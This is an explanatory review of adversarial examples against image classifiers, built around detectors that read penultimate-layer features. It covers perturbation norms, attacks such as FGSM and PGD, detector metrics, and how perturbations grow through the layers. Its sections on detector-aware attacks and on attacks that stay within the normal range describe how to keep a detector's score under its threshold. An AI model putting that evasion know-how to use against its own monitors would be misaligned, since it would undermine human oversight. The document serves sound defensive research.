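# Detecting adversarial examples from a network's penultimate-layer features, and why small crafted perturbations are hard to catch

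## Feature maps, adversarial perturbations and what a detector does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with the usual illustration, a photograph of a panda. A classifier labels the photograph correctly, then gives it a different label after an attacker changes the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that the same alteration can fool a second network trained on different images, so the effect is not specific to a single training run.

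The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. It is crafted if an attacker computes it to mislead a network, and random if it arises without regard to the network, like the grain in a dim photograph.

One family of defences tries to detect altered inputs. These detectors examine the network's internal values, mostly those it computes just before its decision, and flag an input when the values are unusual. Nearly all the evidence about these detectors comes from image classifiers.

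### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-18 is a convenient example because it is small and many detection papers use it or a similar network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) designed it for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its input is a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

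The first layer slides 64 small filters across the picture. At each position a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and the grid of these sums is that filter's feature map. The map has large values where the picture contains the pattern the filter responds to. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's maps, and every so often the network halves the height and width of the grids and doubles the number of filters.

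| Stage | Maps | Grid | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 colour channels | 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
| First layer | 64 | 112 × 112 | 802,816 |
| First group of blocks | 64 | 56 × 56 | 200,704 |
| Second group | 128 | 28 × 28 | 100,352 |
| Third group | 256 | 14 × 14 | 50,176 |
| Fourth group | 512 | 7 × 7 | 25,088 |
| Average of each map | – | – | 512 |
| Class scores | – | – | 1,000 |

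Readers who want to check the sizes can run the code in the textbook chapter *Residual Networks (ResNet)*, which sends a random 224 × 224 input through the network and prints the shape after each stage. (That version takes one colour channel and has ten classes, so its first and last rows differ.)

The last two rows matter most here. The network averages the 49 values of each final map into one number, and the 512 averages form the penultimate vector, h. This step, global average pooling, goes back to *Network In Network* (2013), which fed the averages straight into the function that produces class probabilities. ResNet puts one linear layer in between. For each class c that layer holds 512 weights w_c and an offset b_c, and it computes

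z_c = w_c · h + b_c.

The z values are the logits, or raw class scores, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Class a has a larger logit than class b exactly when (w_a − w_b) · h + (b_a − b_b) is positive.

The picture therefore influences the answer only through h, so an attack that changes the answer must change h. This is the basic reason for looking there. But an attack only needs to push one of these differences past zero, and nothing in the formula requires h to move far or end up anywhere unusual.

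Some writers use "penultimate feature maps" for the 512 grids of 7 × 7, and others for the averaged vector h. A perturbation can change the grids without changing h. For example, if it raises one cell of a map by 5 and lowers another cell of the same map by 5, the average stays the same, and so do the logits. A detector that uses the grids could detect this change and one that uses only h could not, though the change does not affect the classification.

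Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, give the usual reason for using the penultimate layer rather than an earlier one. An adversarial image is typically indistinguishable from the original at the input, but its penultimate-layer features can lie closer to the wrong class than to the right one. They do not conclude that this layer is enough. They cite an earlier comparison in which a nearest-neighbour detector did best with the penultimate layer alone, while three other detectors did best with every hidden layer.

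### Budgets and norms

"Slightly" needs a number. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two measures of the size of δ recur throughout the literature:

- The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|, is the largest change to any single value.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), is the ordinary length of δ as a vector with d entries.

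The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. An adversarial example within the budget is a valid image x′ that satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and gets a wrong label. In an untargeted attack any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack requires a particular one.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps on that scale. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below zero. All 150,528 values can change at once.

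The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same two changes in opposite order. If all 150,528 values in an image change by 8/255, the Euclidean norm of the change is (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. Switching a single value from 0 to 255 gives a size of exactly 1 in both norms. The spread-out change is therefore about 32 times smaller than the single switch in the maximum norm, but 12 times larger in the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, the same 8/255 limit allows a Euclidean norm of at most 1.74, so a Euclidean limit chosen for one dataset means little on another with images of a different size.

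Neither norm accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* before using both. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best argument for the maximum norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. Real classifiers do respond to changes about that small. In what they call an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large ImageNet network misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. By that standard 8/255 is large, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice can often use much less.

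### The attacks that detectors face

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two kinds. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation within a given budget ε that causes the worst error, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes any error. These are quite different targets for a detector, because fixed-budget attacks tend to produce confident mistakes and minimum-norm attacks tend to leave the image just across the boundary between two classes.

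- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, aims at a wrong answer in a single step. It uses the whole budget, since its inventors wanted speed and not the smallest change.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, aims at the most damaging change within the budget and takes many small steps to find it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It is a fixed-budget attack and usually ends up using most of what it has.
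- The Carlini–Wagner attack aims at the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong label. A variant asks for extra confidence in that label and accepts a larger change in return.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also looks for a minimal change, one that takes the image just across the nearest class boundary.
- Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, aims at a wrong answer with access to nothing but the classifier's scores. It uses almost the whole budget at every step.
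- AutoAttack aims at a dependable verdict on whether any change within the budget succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled it from two versions of PGD, Square Attack and a minimum-norm method called FAB.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, partly because of programming errors. So when a paper reports that its detector catches "PGD", the result depends on the implementation, the perturbation budget and the number of steps.

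### Why people turned to detection

It is hard to build a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly. Defensive distillation, an early proposal that trains a second network on the soft outputs of a first, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it with attacks that succeeded every time. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and all but one were less accurate under attack than originally reported. For 13 of them, the drop was more than 10%. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, was among the few approaches that remained effective, but in 2017 the network of Mądry and colleagues was only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack.

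Detecting an adversarial input looked easier than classifying it correctly. A detector only has to decide whether an input is adversarial, not find its correct label. It can be added to an existing classifier without retraining, whereas a robust classifier may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. For some uses, rejecting the input is also the right response. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) gives the example of authentication, where a system that controls entry to a building can refuse to open the door without identifying the person.

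### Scores, thresholds and errors

A researcher who has both the original and the altered image can make a paired comparison by running each through the network and measuring how far the perturbation moved h. A deployed detector has only the image it receives, so it needs a stand-in for the original, such as a cleaned-up copy of the input or the stored features of training images. Most differences between detectors come from the choice of stand-in.

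Each comparison produces a single number, the detector score, and the system flags any input that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Wang and colleagues describe a system in which the detector receives copies of the classifier's feature maps. When the detector flags an image, the system alerts an administrator and withholds the classifier's answer.

Ten invented scores are enough to explain the measures. Suppose five clean images score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and five adversarial images score 35, 50, 60, 80 and 90. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold:

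| Threshold | Adversarial images flagged | TPR | Clean images flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 45 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 75 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

A TPR without its FPR is therefore nearly worthless: a threshold of zero catches every attack and every innocent picture too.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The five adversarial and five clean scores form 25 pairs. The adversarial score of 35 is higher than three of the clean scores, 50 and 60 are each higher than four, and 80 and 90 are each higher than all five. The adversarial score is therefore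 higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

Two sets of scores with the same AUROC can differ in how many attacks they catch at a low false-alarm rate. If the adversarial score of 35 is lowered to 15 and the clean score of 70 to 45, the count of wins is still 21, so the AUROC is still 0.84. But a threshold of 47 now catches four of the five attacks with no false alarms, while the original scores allowed only two. When very few false alarms are tolerable, the TPR at a low, stated FPR is the better measure, and the AUROC is a rough guide.

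### What the attacker knows

All of these measures depend on how the attacker made the adversarial images. In a detector-unaware attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier alone, without trying to control the detector's score. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation that both produces a wrong label and keeps the detector's score under the threshold.

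Wang and colleagues treat the first situation as typical. They assume the attacker knows the classifier completely, because the best architectures are public, but knows nothing about the detector, because detection results are generally inaccessible. They think attackers rarely gain access to the detector, through a rogue employee or a compromised server. Miller and colleagues lean the same way. They accept that secrecy protects a classifier poorly, but find it less plausible that the attacker also has full knowledge of the detector.

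It is not obvious why keeping the detector secret should work better than keeping the classifier secret. Researchers publish detectors with code, just as they do classifiers. A system that withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image may well reveal the detector's verdict to whoever sent the image. Miller and colleagues themselves note that attacks designed against specific defences have defeated quite a few of them. Testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector is still a useful first check, since a detector that fails this test is unlikely to catch a better-informed attacker.

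The usual measure for the harder test is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still handles correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. A flagged attack counts as handled correctly, so the attacker has to get past both the classifier and the detector. In the ten-score example with the threshold at 45, if a detector-aware attacker brings all five adversarial images down to a score of 44, the TPR falls from 80% to zero. The AUROC falls only from 0.84 to 0.80, because 44 is still higher than four of the five clean scores.

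## How a small change to the input grows through the layers

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 must move the penultimate vector h far enough that a wrong class scores higher than the right one. The layers before h amplify the small pixel changes into this movement. Researchers measure the growth by comparing the clean and perturbed versions of the same image at every stage of the network.

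### Running the comparison

The procedure needs the original x, the altered image x′ and the trained network.

1. Run x through the network and store the values that each stage produces. Write z_k(x) for the values after stage k, strung out into one long vector, with z_0(x) standing for the image itself.
2. Run x′ through the same network and store z_k(x′).
3. At every stage, compute a distance between z_k(x) and z_k(x′).

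Researchers repeat this for many images, and often do it again with random changes, to see how much drift any disturbance would cause. Three distances are common:

- Cosine distance is 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u and v are the two feature vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths.
- Relative distance is ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖ / ‖z_k(x)‖, the change as a fraction of the size of the original features.
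- Normalised squared distance is d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖₂² / D_k, where D_k is how many numbers stage k produces. It is the average squared change per number.

Suppose a stage produces two numbers and the original image gives (3, 4). If the altered image gives (6, 8), the relative distance is 1 and d_k is 12.5, but the cosine distance is zero because both features have doubled. If the altered image gives (4, 3), the relative distance is 0.28 and d_k is 1, but the cosine distance is 0.04. Cosine distance alone would miss the larger change.

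Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use d_k to define the growth from one stage to the next:

A_k = d_(k+1) / d_k.

An A_k of 1 means that the average squared change per number stays the same, and an A_k of 4 means that the typical change per number doubles. In practice, 0.0001 is added to the denominator to keep the ratio finite when d_k is close to zero. This constant is not quite negligible at the image itself, where changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a d_0 of only 0.00098.

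### Why a layer can enlarge a change

For a small perturbation δ, calculus gives a first-order approximation:

z_k(x + δ) − z_k(x) ≈ J_k δ.

J_k is the Jacobian of the network up to stage k, a matrix with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which its row's feature changes with its column's pixel value. For a single layer that only computes weighted sums, the relation is exact, because subtracting Wx + b from W(x + δ) + b leaves Wδ (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018, *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome*).

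The Jacobian of several layers is the product of their individual Jacobians, so each layer multiplies the change it receives from the previous layer. If each of ten layers stretched the change by a factor of 1.5, the change would grow by a factor of about 58. Real layers stretch some directions and shrink others, so random noise grows less than a crafted perturbation of the same length.

The approximation gets worse as δ grows. Most of these networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A perturbation that pushes a value across zero switches a feature on or off, which changes the Jacobian.

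The Lipschitz constant covers changes of any size. A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. Yun and colleagues apply the idea to one layer at a time. Any observed pair of images gives a lower bound on a layer's constant, because the constant has to cover that pair too, and A_k converts into such a bound:

‖z_(k+1)(x′) − z_(k+1)(x)‖ / ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖ ≥ √(A_k × D_(k+1) / D_k).

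In ResNet-18, the second group of blocks produces 100,352 numbers and the third produces 50,176. If A_k between them were 9, the third group would have stretched the ordinary Euclidean distance by a factor of at least √(9 × 0.5), or about 2.1. Yun and colleagues call growth far above the range for harmless changes a "layer-wise Lipschitz violation". The phrase is a little misleading, since the pair breaks no actual bound and only shows that the layer's Lipschitz constant must be large in that region.

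### How far the penultimate vector has to move

The last layer is linear, so here the requirement is exact. Let m be the lead of class a over class b, meaning the difference z_a − z_b between their logits for the original image. If the perturbation moves the penultimate vector from h to h + Δh, the lead becomes

m − (w_b − w_a) · Δh.

Class b draws level when (w_b − w_a) · Δh equals m. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the attacker needs

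‖Δh‖ ≥ m / ‖w_b − w_a‖.

If class a leads class b by 6 and the weight difference w_b − w_a has length 1.5, the feature vector h has to move at least 6 / 1.5 = 4 units to reach the boundary between the two classes. The shortest path is straight along w_b − w_a. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) give the same formula for this distance in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

An untargeted attack needs to cover only the smallest of these distances across all rival classes. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest logit. If class c's logit is 9 below class a's and the difference between their weight vectors has length 3, then c is 9/3 = 3 units away, closer than b.

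Suppose an attack moves h by 10 units, with a component of 4 units along w_b − w_a. The perpendicular component is √(100 − 16), or about 9.2 units, and doesn't affect the choice between a and b, though it may affect other classes. In a network with ten classes, the differences between the weight vectors span at most nine directions. If h has 512 entries, that leaves at least 503 directions in which h can move any distance without changing any comparison between logits. An attack doesn't need to move h in those directions, so any movement there is a by-product of how the attack works, and a detector that uses it depends on the attacker not removing it.

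Whether the change has grown by the time it reaches h depends on the measure. On a 224 × 224 photograph, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 12.2. A movement of 4 units in h is a third of that, so the perturbation could shrink on its way through the network and still change the answer. But the average squared change per number rises from 0.00098 in the image to 16/512, or 0.031, in h, a 32-fold increase.

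### Crafted and random changes compared

In the 2018 poster *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, Jonas and Evans made two altered copies of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one with an untargeted FGSM attack and one with a random perturbation. They ran the originals and copies through a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, and plotted each copy's cosine distance from the original at every activation layer. The distance rose through the network for both copies and was higher for the FGSM copy.

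This pattern is expected, and 10,000 pairs is a good sample. But the poster leaves out the perturbation budget for this comparison and whether the random changes were as large as the crafted ones. Jonas and Evans used a budget of 0.1 in their detection test on the same dataset, about three times the usual 8/255. Their detector used a cleaned-up copy of the input in place of the original.

In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) measured the average Euclidean distance between the deep features of each altered image and those of its original, using 1,000 test images from MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits.

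| Perturbation of MNIST images | Average feature distance |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 36.13 |
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | 102.64 |
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 96.44 |

The noise is a fairer comparison. If 0.3 is its standard deviation, it and the FGSM perturbation both have a Euclidean length of about 8.4 before any clipping to the valid pixel range. The crafted perturbations moved the features 2.7 to 2.8 times as far as the noise did. PGD, which is normally the stronger attack, moved them slightly less than FGSM did, so this distance does not measure how dangerous an attack is.

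A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255 and is workable on MNIST only because the digits are close to pure black and white. Liu and colleagues took the features from the last convolutional stage, which is followed by two fully connected layers of 200 units before the class scores. Their distances are therefore for deep features, but not strictly for the penultimate layer.

The most convincing evidence that a perturbation's growth inside the network matters comes from an attempt to repair attacked images. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to remove adversarial perturbations from ImageNet photographs by moving the pixels back towards their original values. On images attacked with a budget of 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy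 fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

Liao and colleagues computed the relative distance from the original images at each layer of the Inception v3 classifier, using attacked, cleaned-up and Gaussian-noise versions of 30 images. The cleaned-up images started much closer to the originals than the attacked images did. The small remaining difference then grew from layer to layer, and by the top of the network it was close to the level of the full attack and well above that of random noise. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect.

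A second denoiser was trained to match the logits of the original image rather than its pixels. Its output had more pixel-level noise than the attacked images, but the change in the final layer was close to that caused by random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. So an image with less pixel noise can still disrupt the network more than one with more noise. The layer-by-layer curves come from only thirty images, which is a small sample, but the accuracy figures come from a test set built from 10,000 photographs.

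Chen and colleagues found the same rise with depth in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, using 200 images from each of 100 classes. The relative distance was small in the early layers and increased towards the end for FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM, and DeepFool. DeepFool looks for a minimal change, so the growth is not just a result of attacks that use a large perturbation budget. They did not test random noise themselves and relied on Liao and colleagues for that comparison.

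How far an attack moves an image's features doesn't show which class they end up resembling. Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, tested which class they resemble by giving each image the label of the stored training image with the most similar features, at four depths of VGG-16, a 16-layer network. For clean images, this label was right at least 95% of the time at every depth. For images attacked with FGSM, it was right 69% of the time at layer 4, 45% at layer 7, 26% at layer 10 and 23% at layer 13. The features of most attacked images therefore still resembled the right class at layer 4, but by layer 7 most resembled a wrong one.

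### Where the growth happens

A small change to the input could grow gradually at every layer or jump at a few of them, and which of these happens affects which layers a detector should read. A specialist in adversarial attacks raised this question with Cao, Liu and colleagues while they were designing the visual analysis tool described in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The tool extracts the neurons that matter most to a prediction and shows where their paths diverge for two images. In one case study, a photograph of a panda and its adversarial copy followed similar paths up to a particular layer. There, the neurons that respond to the outline of the panda's ear failed on the adversarial copy, and later the network wrongly detected a monkey's face. This is an example of a jump, but it comes from a single pair of images.

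Yun and colleagues put numbers on the question. They took three datasets (CIFAR-10, its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and ImageNet) and four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13), which makes 12 combinations. For each they did the following:

1. They applied harmless changes, namely random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and computed the growth A_k at every transition between stages.
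2. For each transition, they set an upper bound for harmless growth at the mean plus three standard deviations.
3. They attacked the same networks with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and counted how often the growth exceeded its bound at one transition or more.

Harmless changes exceeded a bound in 3.57% of cases, and attacks did so in 87.51%. For the attacks, the single largest A_k accounted for 70% of the sum of all the A_k values on average. The location of that largest value varied with the dataset and the network:

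| Dataset | Networks | Attacked inputs beyond a bound | Share of growth at the largest transition | Usual place of the largest transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 98%, 90% | 90%, 76% | Penultimate layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 96%, 97% | 67%, 63% | Penultimate layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83%, 84% | 60%, 51% | Third to fourth group of blocks |
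| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82%, 84% | 80%, 78% | Fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 85%, 86% | 76%, 71% | Third to fourth group of blocks |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84%, 82% | 53%, 78% | Image to first block |

This is the broadest measurement of its kind, and the gap between 4% and 88% is too large to dismiss. It supports the idea that attacks cause unusual jumps, but there are three reasons to be careful about what the figures mean.

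The crops and flips are an easy comparison. A flipped photograph differs from the original at nearly every pixel, so d_0 is already large and the later ratios have little room to rise, whereas an attack starts from a tiny d_0. A high A_k therefore identifies changes that are small at one stage and much larger at the next, and these need not move h further than a flip or a crop does. Random noise of the same size as the attack is a harder comparison, but the 3.57% figure combines it with the crops and flips.

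Yun and colleagues' summary gives no figure for harmless changes to compare with the 70% for attacks, so it can't show that concentration at one transition is specific to attacks.

Finally, dividing by D_k affects where the peak appears. In the earlier example, h moves 4 units to close a lead of 6. Suppose that logit a falls by 3, logit b rises by 3 and the other logits don't change, so the total squared change is 18. With ten classes that is 1.8 per logit, compared with 0.031 per entry in a 512-entry penultimate vector, so the growth is about 58. The same attack gives a growth of about 6 with 100 classes and below 1 with 1,000. This may partly explain why all four CIFAR-10 networks peak at the last transition and none of the others do.

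If the CIFAR-10 peak is real, detectors that read only the penultimate layer would miss the largest jump, which comes just after that layer. The ResNet results on the two larger label sets are more encouraging for them, because there the jump comes on the way into the final group of blocks, whose averaged output is h.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports a similar late jump using a different measure, the number of features each input activates in a ResNet-18. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

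In these 2025 measurements, clean images and PGD images differed most at the end of the network. PGD images activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean ones through the first three groups of blocks, and 2.8 times as many at the fourth. FGSM images activated about 1.3 times as many features as clean ones at the first layer, but only 1.02 times as many at the fourth group. On MNIST, FGSM had moved the deep features slightly further than PGD had, so the two attacks can rank differently depending on whether one counts active features or measures distance.

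### Results that depend on the measure

Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, found a different pattern of growth across the layers. They ran 1,000 images from TinyImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet, through five networks and compared the features of original and attacked versions at selected layers. The Euclidean distance, divided by the number of values in the layer's output, stayed small through the convolutional layers and rose sharply in the fully connected layers at the end. Cosine distance instead increased in the convolutional layers, steadily in some networks and unevenly in others, then fell at the end in every network except a 50-layer ResNet.

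Some of this disagreement probably comes from dividing each distance by the number of values in the layer. A Euclidean distance of 10 becomes 0.0001 when divided by 100,352 and 0.05 when divided by 200, so any network that ends in a small layer is almost certain to show a late jump. The attacks were also weak in some of the tests. Yoon and colleagues computed them on a separate ResNet-18, and the five networks still classified between 91% and 99% of the images correctly under the mildest one. Images that a network still classifies correctly are weak evidence of how adversarial examples travel through it. The stronger attacks, which cut accuracy to between 28% and 41%, did produce larger distances.

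Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, displayed feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for clean photographs and for copies attacked by PGD with a budget of 16/256. The maps for clean photographs were active mainly where the object was, while those for attacked copies were also active all over the background. They found this noise hard to measure and to compare between models, because changing the architecture or the training shifts the scale of all the features. They still thought the noisy appearance reflected something real.

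Multiplying every entry of h by ten and dividing every weight in the last layer by ten leaves the logits, and so the network's answers, unchanged, but makes every distance between penultimate vectors ten times larger. Raw distances are therefore not safe to compare between networks. The minimum movement m / ‖w_b − w_a‖ also becomes ten times larger, so the ratio of the actual movement to the minimum one stays the same and is safe to compare.

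Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, divide the displacement an attack causes by the typical distance between two clean images in the same network. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on MNIST, three normally and 45 with adversarial training, using three kinds of single-step attack and five perturbation budgets. They then compared 1,000 test images with their attacked copies at the penultimate layer, after compressing its 64 features into three coordinates. Adversarial training never produced a larger displacement than ordinary training.

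But displacement and accuracy did not move together. The table shows the results under FGSM at the largest budget:

| Training | Displacement | Accuracy lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.414 | 0.856 |
| Against an attack scaled by the largest gradient entry | 0.300 | 0.721 |
| Against FGSM | 0.206 | 0.326 |

When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network against the attack it had trained on, the ranking changed. The network trained on the scaled attack lost the least accuracy, even though it had the largest displacement of the adversarially trained networks at the three highest budgets. One reason is that the scaled attack is mild. Only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full budget, and at one budget the attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 0.055, compared with 0.232 for FGSM. Another possible reason, based on the formula for the minimum movement,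 is that accuracy depends on how far h moves towards a particular boundary, while displacement counts movement in every direction. These are tiny networks on an easy dataset, so the exact numbers won't carry over to large image classifiers.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Some attacked inputs look ordinary even on a measure that suits attacks well. Yun and colleagues combined their bound on growth with a bound on how unstable the network's output is when the image is mildly transformed. On average, 7.26% of attacked inputs exceeded neither bound. The share was 0.06% for PGD, 6% for FGSM, 9% for AutoAttack and 14% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

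These percentages cover every input the attacks produced, including any that may have kept the right label. This matters most for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In a separate test by Yun and colleagues on a 110-layer ResNet, the classifier still labelled 47% of the Carlini–Wagner inputs correctly and none of the PGD inputs, so some of the 14% are probably failed attacks.

Other attacks may succeed with very little change to the deep features. Liu and colleagues distinguish originals far from a class boundary, where an attack has to disturb the deep features heavily, from originals close to one, where the original and adversarial images can have almost identical features. If class a leads class b by only 0.3 instead of 6, and the weight difference still has length 1.5, then h has to move only 0.2 units to reach the boundary.

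## Why crafted perturbations differ from random noise

A crafted perturbation moves a network's deep features further than random noise of the same size, and it can change the predicted label even when much larger noise does not. This is mainly because an image has many pixel values, so an attacker can make thousands of tiny changes that all push a score the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

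### The linear case

A two-class linear classifier computes a score s = w · x + b from the d pixel values x of an image, and picks class a if the score is positive and class b if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, the sum of the products w_i δ_i. Suppose each pixel value may change by at most ε.

An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε|w_i|, so the score falls by ε‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ = |w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|.

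Now suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. Each product is +εw_i or −εw_i with equal probability, so the average change in the score is zero. The variances of the products add, so the typical change (the square root of the total variance) is ε‖w‖₂.

With four pixel values, weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and ε = 0.1, the crafted perturbation changes the score by 0.4. If coin tosses set the sign of each pixel's change instead, six of the 16 equally likely outcomes leave the score unchanged, eight change it by 0.2 and two change it by 0.4. The typical change is 0.2, half that of the crafted perturbation.

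In general the crafted change is ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ times the typical random one. This ratio is largest when all the weights have the same magnitude, and it then equals √d:

| Images | d | √d |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 55 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 |

Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 images has weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01, and it gives some image a score of 0.5. With ε = 8/255, the crafted perturbation lowers the score by 0.96 and changes the label. Random noise typically changes the score by 0.017, so changing the label would require a change almost 29 standard deviations from the average.

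Real weights are unequal, which lowers the ratio. If they follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 0.8√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. If only one pixel value has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 and tested it on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. They also tested noise as a defence for a small non-linear network. With ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε and 90.4% after training with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε. Adversarial training with the same budget reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise almost never pushes an input in the adversarial direction, so training on it teaches a network little about that direction.

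### Why a random direction is almost perpendicular to any chosen one

A random direction is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry, each square averages 1/d, so each number is typically about 1/√d in size. The component along w has the same typical size, because rotating the axes so that one points along w doesn't change the distribution of random directions.

In three dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of 0.58 along w. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical component is 0.018, which puts the vector within about one degree of perpendicular to w. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it is within about 0.15 degrees.

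If random noise has length L, the distance it moves an input toward a flat boundary follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about L/√d, where d is the input dimension. A bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so noise changes the label 1% of the time when L is about √d/2.33 times the distance to the boundary.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for every linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs, the random noise needed to cause a 1% error rate is between √d/3.3 and 1.07√d times as long as the smallest crafted change. They then measured both lengths for classifiers that separate handwritten 4s from 5s, after scaling every image to length 1. For a linear classifier, the smallest crafted change averaged 0.08 and the noise 0.97, about as long as the image itself. The ratio is about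 12, which matches √784/2.33 for these 784-pixel images. For classifiers built from second- and third-degree polynomials, the ratios were 11 and 10.

### Noise with a little choice in it

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied perturbations between pure noise and a full attack. Their attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions. Each random direction captures about 1/d of the squared length of w, so m of them capture about m/d of it. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one.

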